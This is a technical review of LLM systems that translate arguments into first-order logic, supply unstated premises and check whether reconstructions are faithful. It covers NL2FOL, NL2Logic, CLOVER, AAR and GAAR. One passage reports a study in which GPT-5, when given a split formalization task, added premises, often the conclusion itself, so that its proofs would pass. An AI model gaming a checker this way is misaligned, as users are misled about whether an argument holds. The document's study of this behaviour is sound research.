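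A mistaken label can have the same kind of effect. The code labels the two objects *equal* when the implication's object is a subset of the claim's, which may be a bug or a deliberate choice. In "Some students cheat, so Harvard students cheat", students and Harvard students then share a variable. If Cheats is the only predicate, the formula is Cheats(a) ⇒ Cheats(a), which is valid.

The split also matters because it determines which object belongs to the claim. If the model swapped the two halves of the cheese argument, the claim would be about all tall people and the implication about one tall man. The program would record the man and the people as equal, and the solver would probably find the argument valid, which would be a reasonable answer for the swapped argument.

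### One call or many

Lalwani and colleagues tested whether all these stages were necessary by asking models to translate whole arguments in a single call, with a few-shot prompt. Llama produced no formulas and responded that it couldn't understand the prompt. Over 95 percent of the larger models' outputs had syntax errors (a missing bracket would be one), so a solver couldn't read them.

That result is now out of date, and it never applied to single-call translation in general. In 2023, GPT-4 translated each of LINC's problems in a single call, and only 13 percent of its formulas had syntax errors. But those problems were already split, while the single call in the NL2FOL test had to start from the raw argument. The format required in the NL2FOL test may also have been less familiar to the models. The NL2FOL comparison is good evidence that splitting the work helped with that task and those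 models, but it doesn't show that models can't write well-formed formulas.

Writing the formula from the earlier stages' output doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty. Reviewers examined 100 wrong predictions and traced 13 to extracting properties and 13 to writing formulas. These counts exclude arguments where a wrong formula happened to give the right answer.

### Building the formula as a tree

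Newer systems can rule out most syntax errors by design. In *NL2Logic* (Putra, Basuki and colleagues, 2026), the language model builds a *syntax tree*, a diagram of how a formula's parts fit together, and ordinary code writes the formula from it. The system processes one sentence at a time. The model first decides whether the sentence is atomic (it states a single property or relation), quantified, or made up of parts joined by a connective. It then identifies only the outermost structure, and the system repeats the procedure on the rest.

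One of the paper's examples is "All people who regularly drink coffee are dependent on caffeine." The outermost piece is "all", so the model records ∀ and rewrites the rest with x as its subject. The rest is a conditional, which the model splits into "x drinks coffee" and "x is dependent on caffeine". Both are atomic, so the procedure stops. The tree now contains ∀x (Drink(x) ⇒ Dependent(x)), which omits "regularly".

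A program goes through the finished tree twice. On the first pass it lists every name, variable and predicate, so that each one is declared in the file. On the second pass it writes the formula in the solver's language. The model doesn't have to place any brackets, but it can still return a faulty piece of the tree. For "Sophia is kind", one model treated "kind" as a verb that needs an object and left the object blank.

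Putra and colleagues tested 13 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They replaced Logic-LM's translation step with NL2Logic and kept everything else the same. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across the models.

| Measure | Logic-LM's own translation | With NL2Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas that run, ProofWriter | 0.01–0.94 | 0.99 |
| Formulas that run, FOLIO | 0.01–0.83 | 0.99 |
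| Correct answers, ProofWriter | 0.01–0.60 | 0.37–0.91 |
| Correct answers, FOLIO | 0.01–0.31 | 0.26–0.41 |

Even the smallest model reached 0.99 on the first measure. Part of that score may come from Logic-LM's correction loop, because the smallest model got the syntax right only 66 percent of the time when Putra and colleagues tested NL2Logic alone on FOLIO.

The bottom row is much less impressive. Nearly all the formulas ran, but the best model got only 41 percent of the problems right. Each problem has three possible answers, so guessing would get about a third right.

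A comparison with *grammar-constrained decoding* also shows that correct syntax doesn't guarantee correct answers. This rival method stops a model from writing any symbol that the formal language's grammar doesn't allow at that position. With the largest model, Gemma 2 27B, NL2Logic produced correct syntax for 99 percent of FOLIO's sentences, against 81 percent for grammar-constrained decoding, but got only 40 percent of the answers right, against 61 percent. Putra and colleagues suggest that breaking sentences down too far may hurt performance when the sentences don't divide naturally from the top down.

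Some of the errors are easy to see in single sentences. "Alice is not a student and does not like coffee" should become ¬Student(alice) ∧ ¬Likes(alice, coffee). Sometimes the model put the "not" outside the "and", giving ¬(Student(alice) ∧ Likes(alice, coffee)). That formula runs, but it allows Alice to be a student as long as she does not like coffee. Words with a hidden negation, such as "unable", also caused errors. The model analysed "John is unable to walk" as the negation of "John is not unable to walk", then analysed that as the negation of the original sentence, and kept repeating the two steps.

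The example that Putra and colleagues use to explain the method contains an error. In the sentence, Rina is either a student who is unaware that caffeine is a drug, or a non-student who is aware of it. If S means "Rina is a student" and A means "Rina is aware that caffeine is a drug", the correct formula is (S ∧ ¬A) ∨ (¬S ∧ A), where ∨ means "or". The printed formula is (S ∧ A) ∨ (¬S ∧ ¬A). It is true when S and A are both true or both false, which are exactly the cases where the sentence is false. A syntax check would not detect this error.

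Mistakes like these can also make the premises contradict each other, in which case they entail every conclusion. Putra and colleagues therefore advise testing whether the premises entail the conclusion, whether they entail its negation, and whether they can all be true together. NL2FOL runs only the equivalent of the first test.

### Choosing the vocabulary

Translating one sentence at a time can also leave related predicates unconnected. Suppose a premise is "John is the father of Alice" and the conclusion is "John is the parent of Alice". Putra and colleagues point out that NL2Logic would create two separate predicates, Father and Parent, with nothing to connect them, so the solver would find that neither the conclusion nor its opposite follows. If this happens often, many answers will be "neither", which might help explain why so many of the FOLIO scores are close to a third. Magnini,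 Liga and Pasetto (2026) describe the lack of shared names as a common limitation of work on translation, and build a system that merges the vocabularies of separate formulas. NL2FOL partly addresses the problem with its NLI check, which is how it connected Love and Like.

*Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a survey by Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), separates the task of choosing a vocabulary, meaning the predicates and names and what each stands for, from the task of translating a sentence into a vocabulary already chosen. Its example is "Every student passed some exam." One formula could use a relation Passed(x, y) between students and exams, another could use a single predicate PassedSomeExam(x), and a third could include grades and require a sufficient one. All three can be correct. But if the next sentence is about *which* exam a student passed,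 PassedSomeExam(x) can't express it, because it has no variable for the exam.

NL2FOL uses its prompts for objects and properties to choose the vocabulary, and its prompt for the logical form to translate the text into logic. A system for analysing arguments has to consider the whole argument when choosing the vocabulary, because the solver can connect a claim to the implication only through shared symbols or a background rule.

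Brunello and colleagues conclude that the strongest reasoning models already translate well when given the vocabulary and a simple instruction to think step by step. A human check found 99.0 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's translations correct, which supports this conclusion. Separate stages are still useful because they produce a written vocabulary and a list of background rules that people can inspect, but given these results, the syntax errors of 2024 are no longer a good reason to use many small prompts. No work found in the survey directly measures how well models choose a vocabulary.

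Indirect evidence suggests that choosing the predicates is the harder part. Vossel, Mossakowski and Gehrke (2025), in *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs*, trained models on nearly 36,000 pairs of sentences and formulas. Giving a model the list of predicates to use improved its performance by 15 to 20 percent. With such lists, their best model reached 70 percent accuracy, ahead of GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528. They conclude that the models handle logical structure well and that choosing predicates is the main bottleneck.

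This probably overstates the problem somewhat. The full collection of about 50,000 pairs contains almost 63,000 different predicates, so predicates can be named in many ways. A model that writes Industrious where the reference formula has Hardworking has made no real mistake, but a test that compares the two formulas will usually mark it wrong. Vossel and colleagues try to allow for this by matching predicates with similar spelling, which doesn't help with synonyms. GPT-4 also wrote most of the reference formulas, and some of those are wrong. For arguments, though, consistency matters more than agreement with a reference, so a model can use Industrious in a claim as long as the implication doesn't use Hardworking for the same property.

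### When a wrong formula gives the right answer

Researchers usually judge translations by whether the solver reaches the right answer, because reference formulas take a lot of work to write and are hard to compare. Brunello and colleagues warn that the solver can reach the right answer even when the formulas are wrong.

NL2FOL's sample outputs include a case of this. The argument is that a woman is standing at a podium, so a person is at a podium. The solver finds it valid, and Lalwani and colleagues count this as a success. The background rule in the formula is ∀f ∀e ∀d (IsStandingAt(d, e) ⇒ IsAt(f, e)). Because it has d on one side and f on the other, it means that if anyone stands at a place, *everyone* is there. It should mean that whoever stands at a place is at that place. The same rule would also validate the argument that a woman is standing at the podium, so the mayor is at the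 podium.

CLOVER, a 2024 system, tries to prevent such errors by dividing the work further and then comparing several attempts. Its designers had found that Logic-LM's translation method did much worse on sentences with a complex logical structure. NL2FOL separates the statements in an argument, while CLOVER also breaks up individual sentences. According to Brunello and colleagues, it extracts a sentence's logical structure, splits the sentence into simpler components, and translates these one after another until it has built the full formula. NL2Logic instead starts from the whole sentence and works down.

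CLOVER then uses a solver to compare candidate formulas for the same sentence. If two candidates are logically equivalent, it keeps either one. If they aren't, the solver finds a situation where one is true and the other false, and a language model uses that situation to choose between them. For the sentence about Alice, the solver might return a situation in which she is a student who dislikes coffee. The model then only has to judge whether "Alice is not a student and does not like coffee" is true in that situation, which is easier than comparing two formulas. This method can't catch a mistake that all the candidates share. If every candidate for the podium rule had the same stray f, the solver would find them all equivalent, and CLOVER would keep a formula with the mistake.

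## How are premises that the argument leaves unstated supplied?

The argument "The weather report predicts rain, so you should take an umbrella" splits easily into a premise r, that the report predicts rain, and a conclusion u, that you should take an umbrella. But the resulting formula, r ⇒ u, is not valid, because a solver finds a counterexample where r is true and u is false. The speaker relied on a rule too obvious to state, that you should take an umbrella if the report predicts rain. Adding this rule as a premise gives (r ∧ (r ⇒ u)) ⇒ u, which is valid. Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an *enthymeme*.

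Most real arguments leave some of their premises unstated. Hitchcock's *The Problem of Missing Premisses* reports that the conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in 6 percent of a sample of arguments from scholarly books and 7.7 percent of a sample from calls to radio talk shows. A solver given only the stated claims would therefore reject nearly all such arguments. In the 3,175 reconstructions that Ryu and colleagues produced, about 41 percent of the premises were unstated, by GPT-5.2's count. Aristotle's explanation was that speakers leave out what their listeners can supply. To show that Doreius has won a contest with a crown for a prize, a speaker need only say that he won at the Olympics, since everybody knows that the prize there is a crown.

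### Comparing properties two at a time

NL2FOL gets its unstated premises from the NLI check on pairs of properties, the one that connected Love and Like in the cheese argument.

In one of the paper's successful examples, the premise is that a baseball player gets ready to catch a fly ball near the outfield fence, and the conclusion is that a person is playing baseball outdoors. The program makes the argument valid by adding two rules: every baseball player is playing baseball, and anyone near an outfield fence is outdoors. Neither rule is always true, since players are not always playing and some stadiums have roofs, but both are reasonable guesses about this scene.

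The method fails when it takes two properties together to entail a third. *NL2FOL* gives the example of a woman who is sitting by herself on a sunny park bench. The conclusion is that she is in a park. The formula is:

(IsSittingOn(a, b) ∧ isParkBench(b) ∧ IsInSun(a)) ⇒ IsInPark(a)

Sitting on something doesn't put anyone in a park, and neither does the existence of a park bench. The argument needs both at once:

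∀a ∀b ((IsSittingOn(a, b) ∧ isParkBench(b)) ⇒ IsInPark(a))

Comparing two properties cannot produce this rule, so the solver finds a counterexample and the system misclassifies a good argument as a fallacy. A better model would not help, because the program never prompts it with the right question.

The number of tests grows quickly when larger combinations are included. Three properties in the claims give 7 combinations to test against each property in the implication, and ten give 1,023. One could test only the largest combination, checking whether all the claims together entail the implication. But the resulting rule just restates the argument as a conditional, which causes another problem, discussed below.

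The umbrella argument would probably fail too. A prediction of rain doesn't entail that anyone should do anything, so an accurate NLI model would label the pair neutral. NL2FOL's rules mostly cover what words mean and what scenes usually contain, while many everyday arguments depend on a rule about what people should do.

### How much the added rules help

Lalwani and colleagues compared versions of the system with and without this stage. Half of the test set was fallacies from LOGIC and half was valid arguments. They made each valid argument by joining a description of a scene to a second description that follows from it. Their main measure, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged arguments that are fallacies) with recall (the share of fallacies that are flagged). The column for valid arguments below is not in the paper, but it follows from the accuracy and recall because the test set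 is evenly split.

| Source of background rules | Accuracy | Fallacies flagged | Valid arguments accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| BART, a small NLI model | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| GPT model, properties only | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| GPT model, properties and sentence | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The rise in F1 from 0.66 to 0.78 understates how much the background rules help. A program that called every argument a fallacy would score 0.67. Without the rules, NL2FOL comes close to doing that and accepts only a fifth of the valid arguments. With the best version of the rules, it accepts about three quarters.

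However, some fallacies now pass as valid. Recall falls from 0.88 to 0.82, although the paper's text describes both precision and recall as improving. This is a small loss for such a large gain, at least on this test set, where the valid arguments are easy to repair because most need only a fact such as "a field is outdoors".

In the best version, the model receives the whole sentence, including the conclusion. This version accepts fewer fallacies than the one that receives only the properties, and slightly fewer valid arguments. The figures therefore show little sign that including the conclusion leads the model to add whatever rule would make the argument work.

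These results probably come from GPT-4o, although the table's caption names GPT-4o-mini. The best row matches the paper's main results for GPT-4o in every figure, while GPT-4o-mini has an F1 of 0.75 there. Even with the best rules, this stage remains the weakest part of the system, accounting for 54 of the 100 errors that reviewers examined.

### Having a model write the missing premises

A language model can also write the missing premises outright, in English, before any translation. The umbrella argument comes from a pair of studies that do this. The earlier one, from March, is Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*. Their pipeline has these steps:

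1. A language model, DeepSeek v3.2, receives a premise and a conclusion and writes one or more statements that lead from one to the other.
2. A parser turns every sentence into an *abstract meaning representation*, a graph with concepts as nodes and labelled arrows for their roles, such as who performs an action.
3. A program turns each graph into a propositional formula. Its smallest parts, called atoms, look like arg0(walk, tiger), which means that a tiger is the one walking.
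4. An embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, compares the atoms. If an atom in the conclusion is similar enough to one in the premises, both become the same letter. If an NLI model finds that they contradict each other, one becomes the negation of the other.
5. A SAT solver tests whether the conclusion follows.

One example has the premise "A tiger is walking in the cage" and the conclusion "A tiger is moving." The atoms for the walking tiger and the moving tiger have a similarity of 0.85, above the threshold of 0.6, so both become x₁. The location becomes x₂. The solver then tests (x₁ ∧ x₂) ⇒ x₁, which is valid.

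Merging atoms in this way makes up for differences in wording but ignores the direction of entailment. Walking entails moving, but not the reverse. Once both are x₁, "A tiger is moving, so a tiger is walking" is also valid. NL2FOL's conditionals can state that one claim implies another without also stating the reverse.

The formulas also use only the connectives "and" and "not". The rule about umbrellas could be written as ¬(r ∧ ¬u), but none of the pipeline's worked examples contains such a rule. When nothing is negated, the solver only has to check whether each atom in the conclusion has a match somewhere in the premises. A bridging statement can therefore help just by using words close to those of the conclusion.

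The March results fit this explanation. Feng and Hunter used two datasets that come with a correct missing premise for each item. ARCT consists of arguments from online debate, and ANLI consists of short stories with a gap in the middle. The table shows, for 250 items where the conclusion should follow, how often the solver found that it did.

| Added premises | ARCT | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.276 | 0.496 |
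| The dataset's correct premise | 0.292 | 0.520 |
| One statement by the model | 0.480 | 0.624 |
| Two statements | 0.496 | 0.660 |
| Three statements | 0.560 | 0.716 |

The correct premises hardly help, while DeepSeek's own statements help much more. This is probably because its prompt called for a chain "finishing with the claim", so its statements tend to use the conclusion's vocabulary. It is unlikely that DeepSeek understood the arguments better than the people who built the datasets. In one ARCT example, the conclusion is "Comment sections have not failed" and the correct premise is "Comments sections are a welcome distraction from my work." A person sees the connection, but an atom about distraction is unlikely to match one about failure.

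The top row shows that even with no premise added, the solver finds that the conclusion follows in more than a quarter of the ARCT arguments and half of the ANLI stories, so the merging must be quite loose.

### The August study

The later study, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026), applies nearly the same pipeline to 112 short argumentative texts in which experts had already marked which statements support or attack which others. Feng and Hunter drew 420 pairs of a premise and a conclusion from these texts, 140 for each of three relations: the premise supports the conclusion, attacks it, or has no bearing on it. The pipeline had to recover each pair's relation.

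Without added premises, it was right for about 43 percent of the pairs, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Adding one premise raised accuracy to 51 percent, and a chain of four steps raised it to 55.5 percent. A fifth step lowered accuracy slightly.

The model received the correct relation before it wrote any premises, so these figures do not measure how well the pipeline predicts relations. If the label was "entailment", the model wrote premises to make the conclusion follow, and if it was "contradiction", it wrote premises to make the two texts conflict. It wrote none for neutral pairs, so recall on those stayed at 0.63, and the whole gain came from pairs where the added premises already reflected the answer. Feng and Hunter acknowledge this. They aimed to explain a known relation, which is reasonable when someone has already mapped the argument.

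Read that way, the result is rather disappointing, because the pipeline recovered only about half of the supporting and attacking pairs even with premises written to fit the expected relation. The experiment also leaves out the most useful control, which is telling the model that two *unrelated* statements support each other and measuring how often the solver confirms it. This would show how easily the method can justify a connection that doesn't exist.

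One of the paper's examples shows how far the added premises can go beyond the original argument. The stated premise is that landfills produce a lot of odour, and the conclusion is that they are a bad way to handle rubbish. Asked for a single premise, the model wrote "Odor is a negative environmental impact," which is close to what most readers would supply. The longer chain goes from odour to poor decomposition, harmful gases, air pollution, damage to health and inadequate waste management, and its sixth step is that inadequate management makes landfills a bad solution. Feng and Hunter always drop the sixth step because it so often repeats the conclusion. The other five are plausible enough, but someone who objects to the smell may never have thought about gases.

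### The premise that makes any argument valid

There is a much simpler way to fill the gap, and it never fails. Whatever the premises P and the conclusion C, add "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." The formula becomes:

(P ∧ (P ⇒ C)) ⇒ C

This has the same form as the museum argument, so no counterexample can exist. It works for the umbrella and park bench arguments, and for the argument that it will snow in Calgary this winter because it always has. It works equally well for "His dog bit me, so all dogs are vicious." GAAR, a reconstruction system built by Ryu and colleagues, follows earlier work in informal logic and uses such a premise for non-deductive arguments.

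The case for adding the conditional is that it turns a hidden step into a sentence people can judge. "If his dog bit me, then all dogs are vicious" is obviously false, so readers can see what is wrong with the argument. With the conditional added, the argument is valid, and the remaining question is whether its premises are true. This also lets good arguments that are not deductive, like the one about Calgary, pass a validity test they would otherwise fail.

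*ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs criticisms in peer reviews of AI papers as valid arguments, and a judge then rates the truth of each premise from 1 to 5. Models agreed with human experts more often when rating separate premises than when rating the criticism as a whole, which is some evidence that spelling out premises helps. The system also gives each premise a weight from 0 to 2 for how far it goes beyond common knowledge, partly because a reconstruction often contains a conditional that makes the argument valid but is trivially true. A weight of 0 removes that conditional from the average.

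The objection to adding the conditional is that any correctly translated argument then passes the solver's check, whether its reasoning is good or bad. The solver can still catch a mistake in the translation or a premise the proof doesn't use, but whoever judges the conditional has to decide whether the reasoning is good.

The conditional is harder to judge than it looks. For anyone who accepts P, deciding whether P ⇒ C is true means deciding whether C is true, which is what the argument was supposed to settle. Consider "Paris lies on a river, so Paris is the capital of France." The added premise is "If Paris lies on a river, it is the capital of France." Both halves are true, so the conditional is true, and the argument is now valid with true premises, though it is still a bad argument. Most readers would object to the conditional anyway because "if" in ordinary English suggests a connection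 between the two halves, but they would be judging that connection, which the formula doesn't contain.

Philosophers of argument had this dispute long before language models. *The paradoxical associated conditional of enthymemes* (Plumer, 2000) collects the opposing views. Michael Scriven thought it obvious that anyone who puts forward an argument assumes the conditional "if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true", and Michael Burke held that adding this conditional is always unobjectionable. Plumer replies that an enthymeme's conclusion, by definition, does not follow from the stated premises alone, so it makes little sense to credit the speaker with assuming that it does. Plumer also takes a regress argument from Lewis Carroll. If inferring C from P commits a speaker to the premise P ⇒ C, then inferring C from P and P ⇒ C commits the speaker to another premise, (P ∧ (P ⇒ C))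 ⇒ C, and so on without end.

The regress is a good objection to the idea that speakers have this conditional premise in mind. It matters less when someone adds the premise once and labels it as a device.

### Relied on, or added to rescue the argument?

A useful reconstruction should supply the premise about umbrellas without making the one about vicious dogs look better than it is. How could a program identify the premises the speaker relied on?

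One test is whether the premise covers other cases. Hitchcock starts from the bare conditional and replaces the terms that occur more than once with variables. "If Doreius has won at the Olympics, then Doreius has won a crowned contest" becomes "Everyone who has won at the Olympics has won a crowned contest." The result can be false even if the original conclusion is true. In the Paris example, the method gives "Every city on a river is the capital of France", which is false because Lyon is also on a river.

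Generalizing an unstated premise can also bring out what a speaker would rather not say. *ISSA Proceedings 2010* takes an example from the argumentation theorists van Eemeren and Grootendorst: "Angie is nosy, since she is a real woman." The bare conditional, "If Angie is a real woman, then she is nosy," is only about Angie, but the general version, "Real women are nosy," states the prejudice the argument depends on.

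It is often unclear how far to generalize an unstated premise. One of Hitchcock's examples is a radio caller who argues that a husband should let his wife go to dance clubs without him, because she wants to feel attractive and he doesn't share that need. Fully generalized, the premise is roughly that you should let others do what they want if they have a reason you don't share. Hardly anyone believes that, and the caller probably didn't either. Hitchcock advises generalizing as far as context and plausibility allow, which leaves a good deal to judgement. Plumer argues that some premises shouldn't be generalized at all. In one example, some farmers in a region make a profit without cheap government water, so any farmer in that region could. The argument depends on how similar those particular farms are, so a farm somewhere else is not a counterexample.

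A model's ability to write a bridge is not evidence that the speaker relied on it. The March study prompted DeepSeek for two chains from the same premise, one leading to the conclusion and the other to something neutral or contradictory. A model that can write both can always produce a chain, so a program needs a way to choose between them.

The solver rarely helps choose between candidate premises. Feng and Bikakis (2026), in *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty*, gave the March pipeline 444 ARCT arguments, each with a correct and an incorrect candidate for the missing premise. In 87 percent of cases, both candidates got the same verdict, so the pipeline could not choose between them. It picked the correct one in 7 percent and failed or picked the wrong one in 6 percent.

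Feng and Bikakis then replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a score for how much the premises conflict with the conclusion and how much of it they already support. They averaged this score over many possible ways of linking the atoms. Ties fell to 7 percent, and correct choices rose to 51 percent. Counting each tie as half right gives 54 percent, not much better than chance. An NLI model that read the premises and the conclusion without using logic chose correctly 70 percent of the time. The logical version records how it reached each score, but that record is of limited use when the choices are nearly random.

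It may help to look at where a premise came from. Someone who had never seen the argument would accept a rule such as "whoever loves cheese likes it", and NL2FOL can find it from the two properties alone. The only reason to accept "If his dog bit me, all dogs are vicious" is that it leads to the speaker's conclusion. A program could test for this by giving a proposed premise to a second model without the conclusion. The test would be imperfect because people do rely on premises that no one else would accept, and a reconstruction that left those out would make their arguments look better than they are.

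Hitchcock doubts that anything is missing. People who reason their way to a conclusion in private aren't aware of having skipped a premise, and they have no audience to be brief for. On this view, the general rule licenses the inference but isn't part of the argument, and the question is whether the rule holds. A program that followed Hitchcock would not have to guess what the speaker was thinking. It could report that the umbrella argument depends on the rule that people should take umbrellas when the forecast predicts rain, and leave the reader to look for exceptions, such as someone who is staying indoors.

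## How can a system check that its version of an argument is faithful to the text?

A solver receives only the formulas a model wrote, not the passage itself, so it can give a correct answer about an argument the author didn't make. A reconstruction is faithful if it keeps the author's meaning without adding to it or distorting it. Checking this requires comparing the reconstruction with the passage, and most systems use a language model to do so.

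### What a solver can't detect

Here is a bad argument: "The museum closes on Mondays. It's closed today. So today is Monday." The museum could be closed for a public holiday, so the conclusion doesn't follow. With M for "today is Monday" and C for "the museum is closed today", a faithful translation has a counterexample where C is true and M is false. The other rows of the table show mistakes a model could make with this passage. The names of the mistakes come from the classification in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026).

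| Version | Formula | Solver's result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | ((M ⇒ C) ∧ C) ⇒ M | Counterexample |
| Mistranslation (conditional reversed) | ((C ⇒ M) ∧ C) ⇒ M | Valid |
| Fabrication (conclusion added as a premise) | ((M ⇒ C) ∧ C ∧ M) ⇒ M | Valid |
| Contradiction (premises that conflict) | ((M ⇒ C) ∧ C ∧ ¬C) ⇒ M | Valid |
| Omission (no rule about Mondays) | C ⇒ M | Counterexample |

The solver's result is correct for every formula in the table. The formula in the bottom row gives the same result as the faithful one, but it omits the speaker's mention of Mondays.

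Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 solve 303 logic problems, three times each, by writing premises and proofs for Lean, a program that checks proofs. When a single prompt covered the whole task, they found no systematic cheating, and both models usually reported failure rather than force a proof. They then split the task so that the model had to settle the premises first and then prove the conclusion from them. With the task split, GPT-5 added premises in 107 runs, and in more than half of the cases they classified, the added premise was the conclusion itself. A program can detect these additions by comparing the premises before and after the proof is written.

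DeepSeek-R1 almost never added premises. It made its errors when translating the problem, and nothing in the proof revealed them. In one single-prompt run, the model translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores and reported a false conclusion as true. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as judge, missed the mistranslation.

### A loop with two tests

Ryu and colleagues built AAR, short for automatic argument reconstruction, in 2025 for their ReviewScore project on peer review. One language model does everything except the validity test:

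1. It copies out the reviewer's conclusion and stated reasons word for word.
2. It reads these alongside the paper under review and writes a full list of premises and a conclusion. It also translates them into formulas, with a key that gives the meaning of each symbol, and writes out a proof.
3. It picks the premises that the proof needs and writes a short program that calls a solver. It also judges whether the proof is circular.
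4. If the argument is circular or invalid, a message about the problem goes back to step 2.
5. Otherwise, the model translates the formulas back into prose.
6. With a new prompt, the model judges whether this prose is faithful to the reviewer's comment. If it isn't, the reasons go back to step 2.

The loop ends when a reconstruction passes both tests. After ten rounds it ends anyway, and AAR returns the last attempt.

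In step 5, the model gets only the formulas and the key, without the reviewer's comment, which makes translation errors easier to spot. If a formula reverses the rule about Mondays, the prose should read "If the museum is closed today, it is Monday", which plainly differs from the passage. The check fails if the model corrects the conditional without saying so while translating it back.

Ryu and colleagues compared the loop with a single attempt, using Claude Sonnet 3.7 for both.

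| Measure | Single attempt | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reconstructions | 89.5% | 100% |
| Mean faithfulness, rated by people from 1 to 5 | 2.91 | 4.47 |
| Passed both of the loop's tests | 36.9% | 93.5% |

On the rating scale, 4 means that one or two minor details need to change, and 3 means that more than two need to change, so a mean of about 4.5 is a good result. The reconstructions took 3.09 rounds on average. Since all of them were valid, the 6.5 percent that never passed must have failed on faithfulness.

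The perfect validity score is a poor measure of how well reviewers reason, because AAR retries invalid reconstructions and, in step 3, prompts the model to add any premise that the proof lacks.

In one of the printed examples, a reviewer wrote that a team could have used one prompt at a time instead of several, which "might have reduced the compute cost" and would be interesting to see. In a single attempt without the loop, the model produced a valid argument that the team *should* have done this. A solver accepts that argument, although the reviewer only made a suggestion. In the loop's version, the conclusion is that the alternative would have been interesting to evaluate, which is much closer to what the reviewer wrote. Ryu and colleagues mark this version as faithful, yet it still includes the premise that using one prompt *would* reduce the cost, when the reviewer wrote only that it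 might.

### What goes wrong outside peer review

AAR assumes that arguments are deductive and free of fallacies. That suits many comments on AI papers, but not most public debate. In March 2026, Ryu and colleagues tested AAR on arguments from debating handbooks, newspaper columns and other sources, including some that models had written. GPT-5.2 counted the faults:

- AAR recast 80.6 percent of inductive arguments as deductive ones.
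- It failed to reconstruct 81.6 percent of informal fallacies properly.
- In 32.2 percent of reconstructions, some premise played no part in proving the conclusion.

The argument about snow in Calgary shows why the recasting matters. A loop that requires validity could change "It has snowed every winter so far" to "It snows every winter", which implies that it will snow this winter. The solver would accept this, but the speaker only described past winters.

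The faithfulness judge accepted many such changes. Its prompt had it check only whether the reconstruction was accurate and complete, and included an instruction to "prefer the strongest sensible reading of ambiguous passages". Of the reconstructions, 44.2 percent misrepresented a premise, 20.0 percent lacked an essential one, and 48.3 percent contained an unnecessary one, such as rhetoric or a paraphrase of another premise.

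### How GAAR changes the loop

GAAR, the generalized version, keeps the basic loop and changes four parts of it.

The model now gets instructions for each type of argument. One version of GAAR distinguishes deduction, induction, analogy and abduction (inference to the best explanation). Another uses 60 types of everyday argument from the work of Douglas Walton and others, such as arguments from expert opinion. For non-deductive types, the instructions call for a connecting premise, so the evidence can stay as the author stated it.

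Before reconstructing an argument, the model checks it for fallacies. An argument with a formal fallacy, such as the one about the closed museum, has an invalid form, so a faithful reconstruction must also be invalid, and GAAR skips the validity test. An argument with an informal fallacy, such as judging all dogs by one bite, still goes through the test with a connecting premise. Misclassifying an argument could keep the loop running forever, because the model would keep revising a fallacy to make it valid or a good argument to make it fallacious. GAAR therefore lets the model change its classification after a set number of rounds.

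The judge now tests each reconstruction separately for *accuracy* (each premise and the conclusion mean what the author meant), *completeness* (all the essential premises are included) and *parsimony* (unnecessary premises are left out). If the reconstruction fails any test, the model gets specific feedback.

Finally, the program uses a solver to remove unused premises. It tries single premises, then pairs, then larger sets, to find sets that prove the conclusion only if every premise in them is included. It keeps every premise that belongs to at least one of these sets. If A and "if A then C" prove the conclusion, and so do B and "if B then C", the program keeps all four premises and doesn't have to choose between independent reasons. For an argument with eight premises, about the average in this collection, there are at most 255 sets to try.

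To see which changes mattered, Ryu and colleagues removed them one at a time and had a judge compare the results with those of the full system. A score of 50 would mean the two were equally faithful. Without any faithfulness test, the score was 25.3, and with the old, coarse test it was 38.2. Removing only one of the three new tests gave scores between 45.9 and 48.6. Detailed faithfulness testing clearly helps, but the evidence for each separate test is weak. The fallacy stage made the largest difference for formal fallacies, where GAAR won 73.6 percent of comparisons with a version that lacked it.

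### An argument about abortion law

One worked example applies both tests to a passage arguing that we should allow abortion because we allow contraception. According to the passage, abortion is in effect no different because it also prevents the development of a potential human being, and the analogy is even closer for the morning-after pill.

In the first round, the model added two general premises. The first was that anything that prevents a potential human being from developing has the same morally relevant property. The second was that if we allow one thing with this property, we should allow all the others. The argument was valid, but the judge rejected it as inaccurate because these premises would also cover abstinence, which the author wasn't discussing.

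The judge also flagged the conclusion. The key had used one symbol for both "we allow" and "we should allow", so the back-translation did not distinguish a fact about current law from a recommendation. In the second round, the model gave the two meanings separate symbols and limited the added premises to contraception and abortion, and this version passed.

The correction about "should" is clearly an improvement. Narrowing the premises is more debatable, because Hitchcock advises generalizing where that is plausible. A critic might raise abstinence and ask why preventing a potential human being should settle the question here if it doesn't matter there. GAAR prompts the judge to reject a general rule that goes beyond the author's intent. This avoids attributing claims to the author that they never made, but it can also hide what the argument depends on.

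Pruning removed the morning-after pill example in the first round because the proof didn't need it, and the example didn't return. The judge still passed the result as complete. But in an argument from analogy, a closer case adds support even if the conclusion follows without it, and a validity test can't measure that support.

### Reading the comparison

Ryu and colleagues compared GAAR with AAR and with models that had only a prompt. Both engines ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking. In the table below, validity is the percentage of reconstructions that were valid. Faithfulness is the percentage of comparisons with GAAR's four-type version that a method won, excluding ties, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 also serving as the judge. A score of 50 means that the method matched that version of GAAR, not that half its reconstructions were faithful.

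| Method | Validity | Faithfulness (win rate against GAAR) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | 40.8 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 39.2 | 32.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking, prompted | 59.2 | 44.6 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning, prompted | 51.7 | 46.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking, prompted | 60.8 | 48.0 |
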